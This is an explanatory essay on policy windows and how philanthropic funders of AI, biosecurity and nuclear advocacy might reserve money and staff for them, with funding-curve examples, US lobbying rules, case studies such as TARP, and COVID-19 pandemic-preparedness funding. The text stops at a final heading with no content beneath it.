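# Policy windows and reserves of money and talent in catastrophic risk advocacy

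## What is a policy window, and what is room for funding?

In most years, legislators spend little time on catastrophic risks such as a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or a disaster involving advanced artificial intelligence, any of which could kill enormous numbers of people. When an event or a deadline draws attention to one of these risks, officials spend some months seeking proposals, taking meetings and passing laws that had been stuck for years. Political scientists call such a period a policy window. The think tanks, advocacy groups and university centres that work on these risks depend heavily on philanthropic money, and their funders have to decide when to spend it.

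When congressional aides are focused on other issues, a foundation with $10 million for pandemic policy has two options. It can spend the whole sum immediately on researchers and meetings with those aides, or invest it and wait for a year when they ask for draft legislation. A dollar may well achieve more then. But the foundation does not know when that year will come, and if it underfunds the field in the meantime, there may be no experienced people left to help the aides. The organisations it supports may also be unable to hire quickly enough to use a sudden large grant.

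So the foundation has to ask how much money and how many people's time a field should hold back for a window, and how much extra money the field can use well once one opens. The answers constrain each other because saving $50 million makes little sense if the field could put only $5 million to good use before attention faded.

### Windows and the events that open them

A policy window is a limited period in which a problem has political attention and policy is easier to change than usual. The term comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued in 1984 that windows open when a recognised problem, a workable solution and a favourable political moment coincide. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), a review of the research that followed, stresses that most windows close before anyone has the chance to exploit them. Attention often moves to another problem before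 officials can work out a solution from scratch. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and ‘pragmatic engagement’*, a study of the Obama administration's 2009 change of policy towards Myanmar, notes that windows also differ in size. The change a window allows might be as small as one budget amendment or as large as a new agency.

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that draws attention to a problem. When the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, the spill ended a long legislative deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) cite that case as one of lasting change. They also cite school shootings, which draw much political attention but rarely lead to new policy. So a focusing event may not open a policy window, and a window may open without one, for instance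 after an election.

DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 fits the term "focusing event" badly. Their definition, which co-author Thomas Birkland developed in the 1990s, requires an event that is sudden and relatively rare, harms or threatens to harm a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. The pandemic built up gradually, did not surprise the experts and spread everywhere. The looser sense of the term is adequate for most purposes, but the difference matters in practice because a crisis that builds over weeks, unlike an explosion, gives a prepared field some warning.

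Scheduled windows open on dates known years ahead, such as when a law comes up for renewal, a treaty expires or a country votes, so advocates can plan staff and money around them. Arms control groups could plan this way for the February 2026 expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia. Unscheduled windows open after a pandemic, an accident or some other surprise, so a funder preparing for one has to keep money or staff in reserve without knowing whether the wait will be two years or twenty.

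Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) says Kingdon's theory is attractive because it explains why political agendas often look random but still follow underlying patterns. Kingdon thought that many windows open on a cycle. Howlett's *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (1998) tested this idea in Canada by counting how often members of the federal parliament mentioned six issues, including acid rain, nuclear power and capital punishment, between 1977 and 1992. It compared the counts with press coverage and with the dates of elections, budgets and other fixed events. Mentions rose in the run-up to elections and just after them. All six issues showed some link with the parliamentary calendar, and none showed the lack of pattern that would be expected if windows opened at random.

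This is encouraging for planners, but the evidence is limited. Many of the correlations were weak, as Howlett acknowledges, and he measured talk rather than legislation. Looking for regular cycles over sixteen years is also a poor way to find events that happen once in several decades. Scheduled windows may well be more common, but the rare unscheduled ones may still matter more for catastrophic risks.

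To use any policy window, a field needs policy capacity, meaning the people, relationships, expertise and drafted proposals that let it influence government. Examples include a former Senate aide who knows which committee clerk to call and a costed plan for testing sewage for new viruses. A reserve is money, people's time or prepared material that a field deliberately keeps available for a future window. A foundation might leave $3 million of its budget uncommitted, a think tank might keep one senior analyst free of fixed projects, and a group of lawyers might update a model bill every year although no legislator has asked for it. The savings that most charities hold against a bad fundraising year are not reserves in this sense, because they exist to keep the charity running.

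### Room for funding is a curve

Room for funding is the amount of extra money a field or organisation can spend before the value of a further dollar falls below the funder's minimum. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, asks what an additional donation would achieve, which may differ a good deal from what past donations achieved. In one of its examples, GiveWell judged that Smile Train, a surgery charity, was short of skilled surgeons rather than funds, so more money would not straightforwardly lead to more operations. A policy institute with only one expert on the regulation of DNA synthesis is limited in much the same way.

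An organisation that does its best projects first gets a little less from each further dollar, so its room for funding tapers off gradually and is not a fixed sum. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) separates two ideas that donors tend to confuse. A strict funding gap ends at a level beyond which more money achieves nothing, and the essay's author suspects that no one believes such a level exists. A relative funding gap ends where the next dollar would achieve more at the funder's next-best option. Room in this second sense depends on the funder's alternatives, so if a rival organisation improves, the room at this one shrinks even though nothing about it has changed. A funder who can save can also keep the dollar for a later window, so the right minimum level of funding in a quiet year depends partly on how good the next window is likely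 to be.

An example shows how a window changes the curve. Suppose that in a quiet year a field's first $1 million achieves 16 units of value, on whatever scale the funder uses. Each further million achieves half as much as the one before, because the best people are already busy and new ones need training. The funder requires at least 4 units from each million. Then a window opens and doubles the value of everything the field does, but the field can't hire any faster than before.

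| Spending | Value in a quiet year | Value in a window |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | 16 | 32 |
| Second $1 million | 8 | 16 |
| Third $1 million | 4 | 8 |
| Fourth $1 million | 2 | 4 |
| Fifth $1 million | 1 | 2 |

In the quiet year the funder should stop after $3 million, which buys 28 units. In the window it should stop after $4 million, which buys 60. The value achieved more than doubles, while the amount worth spending grows by a third. Each million achieves more than it did in the quiet year, but still only half as much as the previous million. Even a window that made every dollar ten times as valuable would raise the room for funding only from $3 million to $6 million. If a funder had saved $30 million for that window, reasoning that a tenfold opportunity deserves ten times the money, the last $24 million together would achieve less than the sixth million alone.

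The result in this example depends heavily on the assumed steepness. The Centre for Effective Altruism describes returns in areas such as research as roughly logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of value. If total value at spending *x* is *a* + *b* ln *x*, the next dollar adds *b*/*x*. This falls to the funder's minimum, *m*, when spending reaches *b*/*m*, so *b*/*m* is the room for funding. A policy window that doubles *b* therefore doubles the room.

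Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, guessed that ten times the money would accomplish about twice as much, though he meant this only for the budgets he was considering. If it held for every budget, returns would follow an even gentler curve, and doubling the value of the work would multiply the room for funding by about 2.7. At the other extreme, if a field can't hire anyone while the policy window lasts, its room for funding doesn't grow, however valuable the work becomes.

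Evidence that money achieves more during a window therefore does not show how much more money a field can use. A funder must separately estimate how steeply returns fall as funding grows, for example by asking organisations what they would do at several different budgets. GiveWell began doing this in late 2009. The answers can change over time. The charity VillageReach first showed room for several million dollars over six years, but by early 2011 it had met its short-term need and had room for about $1.4 million more over the next several years.

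The example also leaves out time. Absorptive capacity is the rate at which a field can turn new money into useful work. A field might use $12 million well over three years but only $1 million of it in the first six months. If the policy window lasts six months, the smaller figure applies. The term comes from development economics. In *Aid absorption*, a research review for the British government's aid department, Haider (2018) writes that the term classically refers to diminishing returns on aid beyond a certain amount, and notes that a fast increase can itself add strain to a system already in trouble.

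In an emergency, need can be great even when there is little room for more funding. Haider reports fears after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti that the country could spend only a fraction of the aid effectively. GiveWell was unsure whether the relief effort had any room for more funding, because many of the worst obstacles were logistical, and it thought the crowd of non-profits might be making things worse. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, it concluded that there was no room, because the Japanese government could pay for the best possible relief itself. Lobbying is very different from disaster relief, and these cases don't show how fast a policy group can grow, but they are evidence against assuming that a field can use more money just because its problem has the world's attention.

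The aid research is also easy to overstate. Haider cites a finding that public investment projects begun during a rapid increase in spending were less likely to succeed, but the effect was relatively small. She adds that reform can raise absorptive capacity. If that holds for policy work too, how much a field can absorb during a window depends partly on whom it hired and trained in the years before.

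### The three fields, and what US non-profits may do

AI policy groups work on rules for the most capable AI systems, such as requirements to test systems before release and report accidents, and agreements between states. The field's non-profits rely on fairly few foundations and individual donors, many of whom made their money in technology.

Biosecurity covers natural epidemics, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks with pathogens. Governments pay for most of the work through their health and defence budgets. Private foundations matter most for independent research and advocacy, which public money cannot easily support.

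Nuclear policy groups work on arms control, nuclear proliferation and the danger of war through accident or misjudgement. Outside government, the field depends on a few private foundations, so it can shrink noticeably when one large donor leaves.

A US group's legal form limits how much of any grant it can spend on changing a law. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, sets out the rules. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but it must stay out of election campaigns, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of what it does. A 501(c)(4) organisation, or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit and do some campaign work, as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. Its donors generally get no deduction.

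Lobbying has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. It covers attempts to influence legislation, whether a group approaches legislators itself or urges the public to do so. Nonpartisan research generally doesn't count, as Chung explains, and neither does testimony that a legislature has officially requested or contact with executive agencies on matters other than legislation. A charity can therefore do a great deal during a policy window without using up its lobbying allowance. However, an article that urges readers to act on a general policy position can count as lobbying even if it names no bill.

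For charities that opt into the expenditure test, that allowance is a specific dollar amount. Under the scale in *Measuring lobbying activity*, a guidance page from the IRS (the US tax authority), a charity that spends $2 million a year on its work can spend $250,000 of it on lobbying. If a window brings in another $2 million, the allowance rises only to $350,000, and it is capped at $1 million however large the charity grows. The law therefore makes the curve for legislative work steep, even if enough staff are available.

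Chung cites an estimate that fewer than 2 per cent of eligible charities have opted in. The IRS judges the rest case by case under a vaguer standard that considers the time and money each charity devotes to lobbying. Private foundations cannot opt in and face stricter rules.

According to the IRS, a charity that loses its 501(c)(3) status through too much lobbying may not later qualify as a 501(c)(4). A group can hardly fix this during a policy window. If it expects to need unlimited lobbying, it does better to set up a separate 501(c)(4) organisation before one opens, and to find donors who will give without a tax deduction.

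## What opens and closes a policy window, and can it be foreseen?

A field can prepare for a policy window only if it has some idea of what opens one. Kingdon developed the multiple streams framework to explain this, based on his research on the US federal government. He argued that identifying problems, working out options and choosing between them are separate activities, often done by different people, and can happen in any order. He rejected the model in which politicians identify a problem, civil servants work out the options and politicians then choose the best one.

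### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon described policymaking as three streams of activity. The problem stream is the competition to persuade officials that some condition is a problem for government to solve. Officials notice a change more readily than a steady state. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that 10 per cent unemployment attracts little attention in a country that has always had it, but a great deal in a country where the rate used to be 6 per cent. Focusing events and signs that an existing programme is failing also draw attention.

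The policy stream is where proposals develop. Researchers, congressional aides, officials and interest groups circulate papers, hold hearings, draft bills, and criticise and amend one another's ideas. This usually takes years. The proposals that survive are technically workable and affordable, fit the values of specialists in the field, and have some chance of being accepted by the public and elected politicians.

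The politics stream covers elections, changes of personnel, pressure from interest groups and politicians' sense of the national mood. It can change overnight. If a committee chair loses her seat, a bill she blocked for ten years may have a chance of passing.

During a policy window, someone can join a problem, a proposed solution and the political will to act. Suppose a dangerous virus escapes from a laboratory, specialists have already agreed on a bill to license such laboratories, and the chair of the relevant committee is keen to act. Someone still has to bring the chair the bill and persuade her that it would have prevented the accident. Kingdon called people who do this "policy entrepreneurs". They may work inside or outside government, and they do better if they are persistent and have access to powerful officials.

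An issue can reach the agenda without leading to a policy. Brookings describes work by Herweg and colleagues (2015), who separate an agenda window, which produces a proposal, from a later decision window, in which politicians adopt or reject it. Øvald (2024) revised this, arguing that the agenda window produces only a commitment to act. Either way, a field needs experts who can explain the problem and people who can bargain for votes.

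Kingdon gave several reasons why windows close. People may believe they have dealt with the problem, or they may fail to get any action and give up. The event that opened the window may drop out of the news, or a sympathetic official may leave. Sometimes a window closes because nobody had a workable proposal.

### Why the proposal comes first

Because attention moves on so quickly, a group that starts drafting when the hearings begin will probably finish after they end. Kingdon therefore pictured advocates waiting around government with their solutions ready until a suitable problem came along.

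A proposal may have little to do with the problem that finally brings it attention. On 31 March 2008, two weeks after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, the US Treasury published a plan to reorganise financial regulation. The press reported it as a response to the crisis. According to Swagel (2009), who worked at the Treasury at the time, the Treasury had long been preparing the plan and had asked for public comments on the subject the previous October.

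A ready proposal may also help keep a window open. Cairney and Zahariadis infer from the framework that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know a solution already exists. Legislators have little time and little reason to dwell on a danger they can do nothing about. If this is right, a field that develops proposals in quiet years improves both its odds of getting a window and its ability to use one.

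A ready proposal still has to compete with others. When a major bill looks likely to pass, many groups try to attach their own measures to it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airport security, national defence and civil liberties all became urgent at the same time. Cairney and Zahariadis note that the crowding is worst after surprises, because nobody knows how long the opportunity will last and everyone tries to finish first.

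### Why some events matter and most years are quiet

Birkland has spent much of his career studying why some disasters change policy. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, which he co-wrote with Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, uses the term "potential focusing event" because nobody can know beforehand whether an event will substantially affect the political agenda. An event is useful to advocates if it lets them argue that the harm would have been smaller "if only" the government had acted. That argument is harder to make when the cause is disputed.

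According to Brookings, Birkland's 1998 work found that an event's effect depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. The last condition makes forecasting harder, because an oil spill in a field with strong advocacy groups may open a window while an equally bad accident elsewhere does not. In *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, Birkland later criticised his own early models for focusing on the features of events and leaving out the state of the proposals and the politics.

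In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs gave the standard account of how attention fades, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first experts worry about a problem while the public takes little interest. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who also become confident that the country can solve the problem quickly. They lose interest as they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, and another issue takes over. Downs thought that attention rarely falls back to its original level, because the agencies and programmes that governments create during the burst carry on. If Downs is right, a field should push for its most expensive measures early, before the argument about costs begins, and should value new institutions that will outlast the public's interest.

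Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy stays the same for so long. Their punctuated equilibrium theory, published in 1993, holds that a small group often controls both how people understand an issue and who takes part in decisions about it. They called this a policy monopoly. While it lasts, policy hardly changes, even if outside conditions change a lot. It breaks when new participants gain access to the places where decisions are made, and policy can then change abruptly. Advocates can speed this up by moving an issue from a hostile forum to a friendlier one, such as from a federal agency to the courts or a state legislature.

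These theories offer reasons to expect long quiet periods and short bursts, but none gives a standard length for a burst. Cairney and Zahariadis say that recurring windows, such as annual budgets, last for a predictable time, but that nobody can know in advance how long a window will last after a natural disaster.

### Do prepared proposals decide the outcome?

In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on AI policy, gabsherm makes a strong version of the case for preparation, arguing that the content of a crisis law depends almost entirely on proposals already written, relationships already built and advisers officials already trust. The essay's three examples, all American, are the 2008 bank rescue, a cybersecurity law passed after the SolarWinds hack, and the PATRIOT Act. It also cites a 2026 Chatham House report in support of preparing policies before a crisis.

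#### The bank rescue

Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP, in October 2008 to stop the collapse of the banking system. First-hand accounts and documents from the time contradict gabsherm's claim that TARP's terms were built largely around a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis hit.

After Bear Stearns collapsed, Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a memo on what to do in another emergency. It went through more than a dozen versions in March and April 2008 and listed four options: buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee. They had in mind a fund of $500 billion.

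The Treasury sent Congress its three-page proposal after the crisis had hit, though sources differ on the date. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability* (2008) describes an unofficial draft of that length which circulated over the weekend of 20 September, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab* reports that congressional leaders received a two-and-a-half-page document that Saturday. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), a memoir by three people who worked on the rescue at the Treasury, dates the proposal to 18 September. Beforehand, the Treasury had only a set of options and some officials who had spent weeks arguing about them. By the time of the proposal, the sum had risen from $500 billion to $700 billion.

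The case still fits Kingdon's framework well. In the spring the Treasury had a problem and several proposals but no political support. Swagel writes that it was unimaginable for Congress to give the Treasury secretary such a fund while the economy was still growing. He also saw the risk of waiting, since officials could ask for the money only by announcing that the financial system was close to collapse, and by then it might be too late. By September the politics had changed, though the options barely had, and Jester and colleagues recall believing for the first time that Congress would act.

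Support was still fragile. Party leaders reached a deal on 27 September, and two days later the House rejected it by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500 share index lost 8.8 per cent that day. On 3 October the House passed a revised bill by 263 to 171.

The Treasury's change of plan after the vote is the best evidence on how preparation works. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, had favoured buying bad assets since the spring, and he and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had promoted that plan in public. Once the law passed, his staff concluded that buying the assets would take too long. There were more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities, and advisers expected even small test auctions to take until December. So the Treasury bought stakes in the banks instead, another option from the spring memo, and presented the programme to them ten days after the vote. The final law allowed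 this because it let the secretary buy any financial instrument other than mortgage assets if he judged it necessary for financial stability.

So the first plan the Treasury carried out was not the one Congress had spent two weeks debating. Preparation helped because officials had more than one option and had obtained powers broad enough to change course. If the Treasury had prepared only a detailed bill for buying mortgage assets, it might have been stuck with that plan.

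#### SolarWinds and the PATRIOT Act

In December 2020, news broke that hackers had broken into US government agencies and companies through software made by SolarWinds. Nine months earlier, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created, had published more than 80 recommendations. According to gabsherm, these recommendations heavily influenced the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022.

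The order of events supports the claim, but it is hard to tell how much the hack contributed. The law came more than a year after the hack was discovered, and in between, in May 2021, a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supply line. Gabsherm adds that the government implemented roughly 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations over five years. If so, the commission succeeded across a wide range of subjects, and its standing in Congress may explain more of this success than any single attack does.

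According to gabsherm, proposals already waiting for political support formed the core of the PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers within weeks of 11 September 2001. This is plausible, since officials could hardly have written so large a law from nothing that quickly. But the essay does not identify the earlier proposals, so how much of the law was old is unclear. Even if the measures had a long history, a law assembled from them in haste could still suit the problem badly.

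#### What the cases can support

As gabsherm acknowledges, all three laws grew out of relationships inside government. The Treasury wrote its own memo, and the Solarium Commission had sitting members of Congress among its commissioners. The cases therefore provide little evidence of what a think tank can achieve with a model bill that no official has read. To get similar results, an outside group would need someone in government to adopt its proposal as their own, which is a reason to spend money on relationships as well as on drafting.

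The choice of cases also favours the conclusion, because each one ended in a law. A fair test would include prepared proposals that failed during a crisis and laws that officials wrote from scratch. School shootings would supply examples of failed proposals, since detailed gun control bills are ready after each one. Prepared proposals seem nearly necessary when a law has to pass in two or three weeks, but they are plainly not enough to get one passed.

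Another case from 2008 gives the two-week figure some support. On 13 July Paulson asked Congress for powers to prop up Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, and the law took effect on 30 July. TARP took about as long from proposal to enactment. An outside group that didn't already have a draft and a contact would have had very little time to get them. With CIRCIA, it would have had more than a year.

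### When no proposal is ready

Some crises are so unfamiliar that nobody could have worked out a proposal beforehand. In *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026) argue that Kingdon's framework describes officials who have too much information and too many ways to interpret it. With a new virus or a new technology, officials may have too little information. Specialists cannot tell whether a proposal would work, so they have no basis for criticizing and revising it over several years, as they usually would. A frightening event may still force politicians to act.

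According to the article, politicians in that position turn to "ad-hoc solutions", temporary measures based on rules of thumb. A common rule is the precautionary principle, under which a government restricts something until there is good evidence that it is safe, as in Europe's moratorium on genetically modified organisms. Politicians may also copy a measure from another field, guard against the worst possible outcome, make a symbolic gesture or put off the decision until they know more.

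The shortage of evidence also changes who has influence. Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect officials to rely on experts with an established reputation, and they expect appeals to values and emotions to count for more. Agreement reached this way is fragile because later research may undermine the original view of the problem. A trusted adviser may therefore be more useful than a finished bill to a field that expects unfamiliar crises. Broad emergency powers, like those in TARP, may also work better than detailed rules when a crisis takes an unexpected form.

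Their argument is mostly theoretical, though they illustrate it with examples, and they say it still needs empirical testing. Even if it is right, a field can still prepare somewhat, because officials can only borrow a measure from elsewhere if somebody has already designed it.

### The problem of hindsight

The political scientist Paul Sabatier complained that policy windows tend to appear out of nowhere in explanations written after the event. Cairney and Zahariadis accept that researchers have not fully explained how anyone knows a window has opened. If the only sign of an open window is that a law passed, the claim that laws pass when windows are open can never be wrong.

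A foundation that looks back over thirty years will easily find the policy windows that produced famous laws, but it will tend to miss the months of attention that produced nothing. It will then underestimate how often windows occur and overestimate what money achieves in a typical one, and both errors will distort its decision about how much to save.

In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe an international network of researchers who have responded by testing shared hypotheses in different countries and political systems. The literature is large, but much of it is superficial. Of 3,459 articles that cited the multiple streams framework between 2014 and 2022, only 334 stated in their abstracts that they applied, tested or examined it.

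Cairney and Zahariadis offer five hypotheses. One is that an issue is more likely to be seen as a problem if an indicator suddenly worsens and many people are affected. Another is that an issue is more likely to reach the top of the agenda if, during an open window, skilled advocates can show officials an available solution that specialists already like. Evidence could count against either claim, which makes them more useful than a loose metaphor. But the hypotheses give no estimate of how much these conditions raise the odds, and testing the second still requires a researcher to recognise an open window.

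Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring attention separately from legislation. Howlett did part of this when he counted mentions of issues in the Canadian parliament. A researcher could go further and decide in advance that, say, five congressional hearings on pandemics within three months count as a window. She could then count how many such periods occurred and how many led to a law. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but she could no longer change it to fit the result.

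### What can be forecast

Scheduled windows are easy to foresee because anyone can look up their dates, but a date doesn't indicate how large the opportunity will be. Legislators can renew an expiring law without amending it, and an election can leave control of every important committee unchanged.

Planners can at best estimate roughly how often unscheduled windows open. If windows open at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*). The table applies this formula to three illustrative rates.

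| Average frequency | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 5 years | 33% | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| One every 10 years | 18% | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| One every 20 years | 10% | 22% | 39% | 63% |

A field that expects one window a decade on average has about a 14 per cent chance of waiting more than twenty years for one. The funder and the people it keeps ready have to be able to tolerate that wait.

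The average is hard to estimate because catastrophic risks provide so few cases. If a field has seen three windows in thirty years, the obvious estimate is one a decade, but under the same assumptions the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one every three and a half years to one every forty-eight. Counting disasters instead of windows gives more data, but the planner must then estimate what share of disasters open a window. If a serious accident happens every five years and a third of them open a window, the field should expect a window roughly every fifteen years.

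The timing of windows is also partly predictable, and planners can use this. Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, six months before Lehman Brothers. Nobody at the Treasury knew in the spring that a larger failure was coming, but officials could see that the danger had grown, and they used the time to write their memo. Public attention may also give some warning. Brookings cites a 2024 study by Schiff which found that public attention to AI on social media preceded attention among US policymakers, but only when the discussion concerned the economy, not ethics. A field can respond to such signs by updating its drafts and freeing some staff when the risk rises, without having to predict the month a window will open.

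## Was the biosecurity field ready to use the attention that COVID-19 brought?

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and few events have given Congress a stronger reason to pay for preventing the next pandemic. By the end of 2022, Congress had reorganised parts of the government's pandemic work but had provided almost none of the tens of billions of dollars that the Biden administration requested for preparedness. Some proposals were ready in time, so the case gives some idea of how much a field can achieve by preparing.

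### The field before 2020

Biosecurity had a good deal of government money before COVID-19. Federal biodefence spending grew quickly after the anthrax letters of 2001, and *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives an estimate of $17 billion for 2019. The policy groups outside government were tiny by comparison. Perhaps the best known was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university think tank. One of its main funders was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which had given the whole field less than $100 million before the pandemic.

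Some policy work was ready. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former senior politicians and officials, had published a national blueprint in 2015. Officials in the Obama administration had left a "pandemic playbook". At an event transcribed in Brookings' *Building Resilience* (2025), Senator Gary Peters recalled leading an investigation into drug shortages. It concluded, about six months before COVID-19 arrived, that the country's heavy dependence on foreign medicines would leave it in a precarious position in a pandemic.

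The scientists were better prepared. According to the White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021), nearly twenty years of federally funded research on coronaviruses had taught them which protein a vaccine should target and how to stabilise it. This let them design vaccines within days of learning the new virus's genetic code. Designing and testing the vaccines took 314 days, compared with several years for earlier vaccines.

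### Who was looking past the emergency?

In 2020 the people who knew most about pandemics were busy with COVID-19 and had little time to prepare for the next pandemic. Some advised governments on masks and testing, while private donors set up new funds such as Fast Grants to pay for urgent research.

*Has anyone done research on why Covid-19 didn't become a bigger warning* (Peter, 2025) is a question posted to an online forum. In reply, a commenter called Davidmanheim blamed the global health security organisations, which he said concentrated on stopping the spread and began to look past COVID-19 only around mid-2021. He thought this was largely a capacity problem but also a strategic failure. By the time anyone was seriously looking at ideas such as a pandemic treaty, he wrote, the window had closed. This was his personal view, and he gave no data.

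At least one group moved sooner. In January 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021), a plan to end the era of pandemic threats by 2030. The plan called for the country to be able to trace any new pathogen from its source, send rapid tests to every household within days and roll out vaccines within weeks. It estimated that even the most ambitious version would cost about $10 billion a year. The commission had four staff members and thanked about a dozen outside scientists and analysts for their help, so a small team was enough to produce a serious proposal in the middle of the emergency.

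Congress was also spending most freely in those months. It passed its last big relief law, worth about $1.9 trillion, in March 2021, two months after the commission's report. A year of the Apollo Program would have cost about 0.5% of that. By Downs's reasoning, this was the time to ask for the most expensive measures. Davidmanheim's complaint is strongest on this point, because money was harder to get by mid-2021.

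### What the White House asked for and what Congress passed

The administration first sought $30 billion for pandemic preparedness as part of the American Jobs Plan, its 2021 proposal for public investment. By August, Democrats in Congress were reportedly considering cutting $25 billion of it, according to Common Dreams' *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021).

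The White House published its full preparedness plan on 3 September 2021. Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, put the cost at $65.3 billion over seven to ten years (White House, *On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, 2021). He wanted at least $15 billion of this in the budget reconciliation bill then before Congress. The Senate can pass reconciliation bills by a simple majority, so the Democrats could have approved the money without Republican votes.

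Lander said the work needed the "seriousness of purpose, commitment, and accountability" of the Apollo Program, and he proposed a "Mission Control" to run it. The commission publicly welcomed the plan. The commission's own ideas may have reached the White House within eight months, but comparisons to the moon landing are so common that the shared language is weak evidence of this. In a transcript from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022), Anita Cicero calls the plan an ambitious framework when addressing the centre's Capitol Hill committee. By then the field had a costed proposal, support inside the White House and people who knew how Congress worked.

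Lander told reporters he was "very optimistic" about the $15 billion. But the reconciliation bill contained nothing close to the $30 billion advocates had sought, according to a Puck story by Theodore Schleifer, quoted on Election Law Blog. Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat whose vote the party needed, then blocked the bill.

In March 2022 the administration tried again with a much bigger request. Its fiscal 2023 budget included $88.2 billion over five years, as set out in the White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022). The largest shares were $40 billion for developing and manufacturing vaccines, treatments, tests and protective equipment, and $28 billion for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Another $12.1 billion was for research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), $6.5 billion for work abroad and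 $1.6 billion for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The administration asked for this as mandatory funding, which Congress does not have to approve again each year.

The request came to about $17.6 billion a year, roughly twice the yearly cost of the 2021 plan on its fastest schedule. But Congress was becoming less willing to pay. Legislators had just removed emergency COVID-19 money from that year's spending law, according to CHEAC's *Congress Passes $1.5 Trillion FY 2022 Appropriations Measure*, though the law did include $200 million for public health infrastructure and $1 billion to start ARPA-H, a health research agency. Semler (2022), in *A timeline of Biden punting on pandemic relief*, counts four failed attempts by the administration to get emergency pandemic money during 2022.

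Congress did pass most of the PREVENT Pandemics Act, a bill by Democratic senator Patty Murray and Republican senator Richard Burr, as part of a $1.7 trillion spending package. The Senate passed the package by 68 votes to 29 and the House by 225 to 201, and Biden signed it on 29 December 2022. The votes are weak evidence of how much support preparedness had, since members were voting on funding for the whole government.

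AAMC's *Pandemic Preparedness Measures Passed as Part of FY 2023 Omnibus*, a summary by the association of US medical schools, lists the act's main measures. The act created a White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and required Senate confirmation of the CDC director from 2025. It also expanded pathogen sequencing, tightened the safety rules for research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and changed how the government manages its emergency stockpile. The association and 40 other organisations had written to Congress in November, urging it to include provisions from the act in the package.

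The act did not provide major new funding for preparedness, as Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022) reported. Congress usually creates a programme in one law and funds it in another, so a new programme may receive little money. The spending package did raise some public health budgets. The CDC received $9.2 billion, an increase of $760 million, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Omnibus Bill Throws More Money at CDC, Does Not Reform It*, a critical article from a free-market think tank. Even if the whole increase had gone to preparedness, it would have been about 4 per cent of one year's share of the $88.2 billion request.

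| Proposal | Sum asked | Period | What Congress provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Program, January 2021 | About $10 billion a year | To 2030 | No programme on this scale |
| Pandemic preparedness plan, September 2021 | $65.3 billion | 7 to 10 years | Nothing through the reconciliation bill, which failed |
| Budget request for fiscal 2023, March 2022 | $88.2 billion | 5 years | No five-year fund; $760 million more for the whole CDC |
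| PREVENT Pandemics Act, December 2022 | No major new sum | None | New offices, rules and programmes |

At the September press call, a reporter pointed out that a commission had recommended running biodefence from the White House five or six years earlier. The new White House office finally put that idea into practice, but without the $65.3 billion it had far fewer projects to manage. Lander's Mission Control was supposed to move money between projects and check every few months that vaccines, tests and treatments were progressing together.

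Tom Frieden, a former director of the CDC, told Axios he was glad of the act but feared people would think Congress had now dealt with pandemics. Kingdon thought this kind of belief was one of the things that close policy windows. Peters, whose committee had made 17 recommendations in 2022, said in 2025 that six or seven were under way and that none had been fully implemented. He thought the biggest problem was funding.

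### Guarding Against Pandemics

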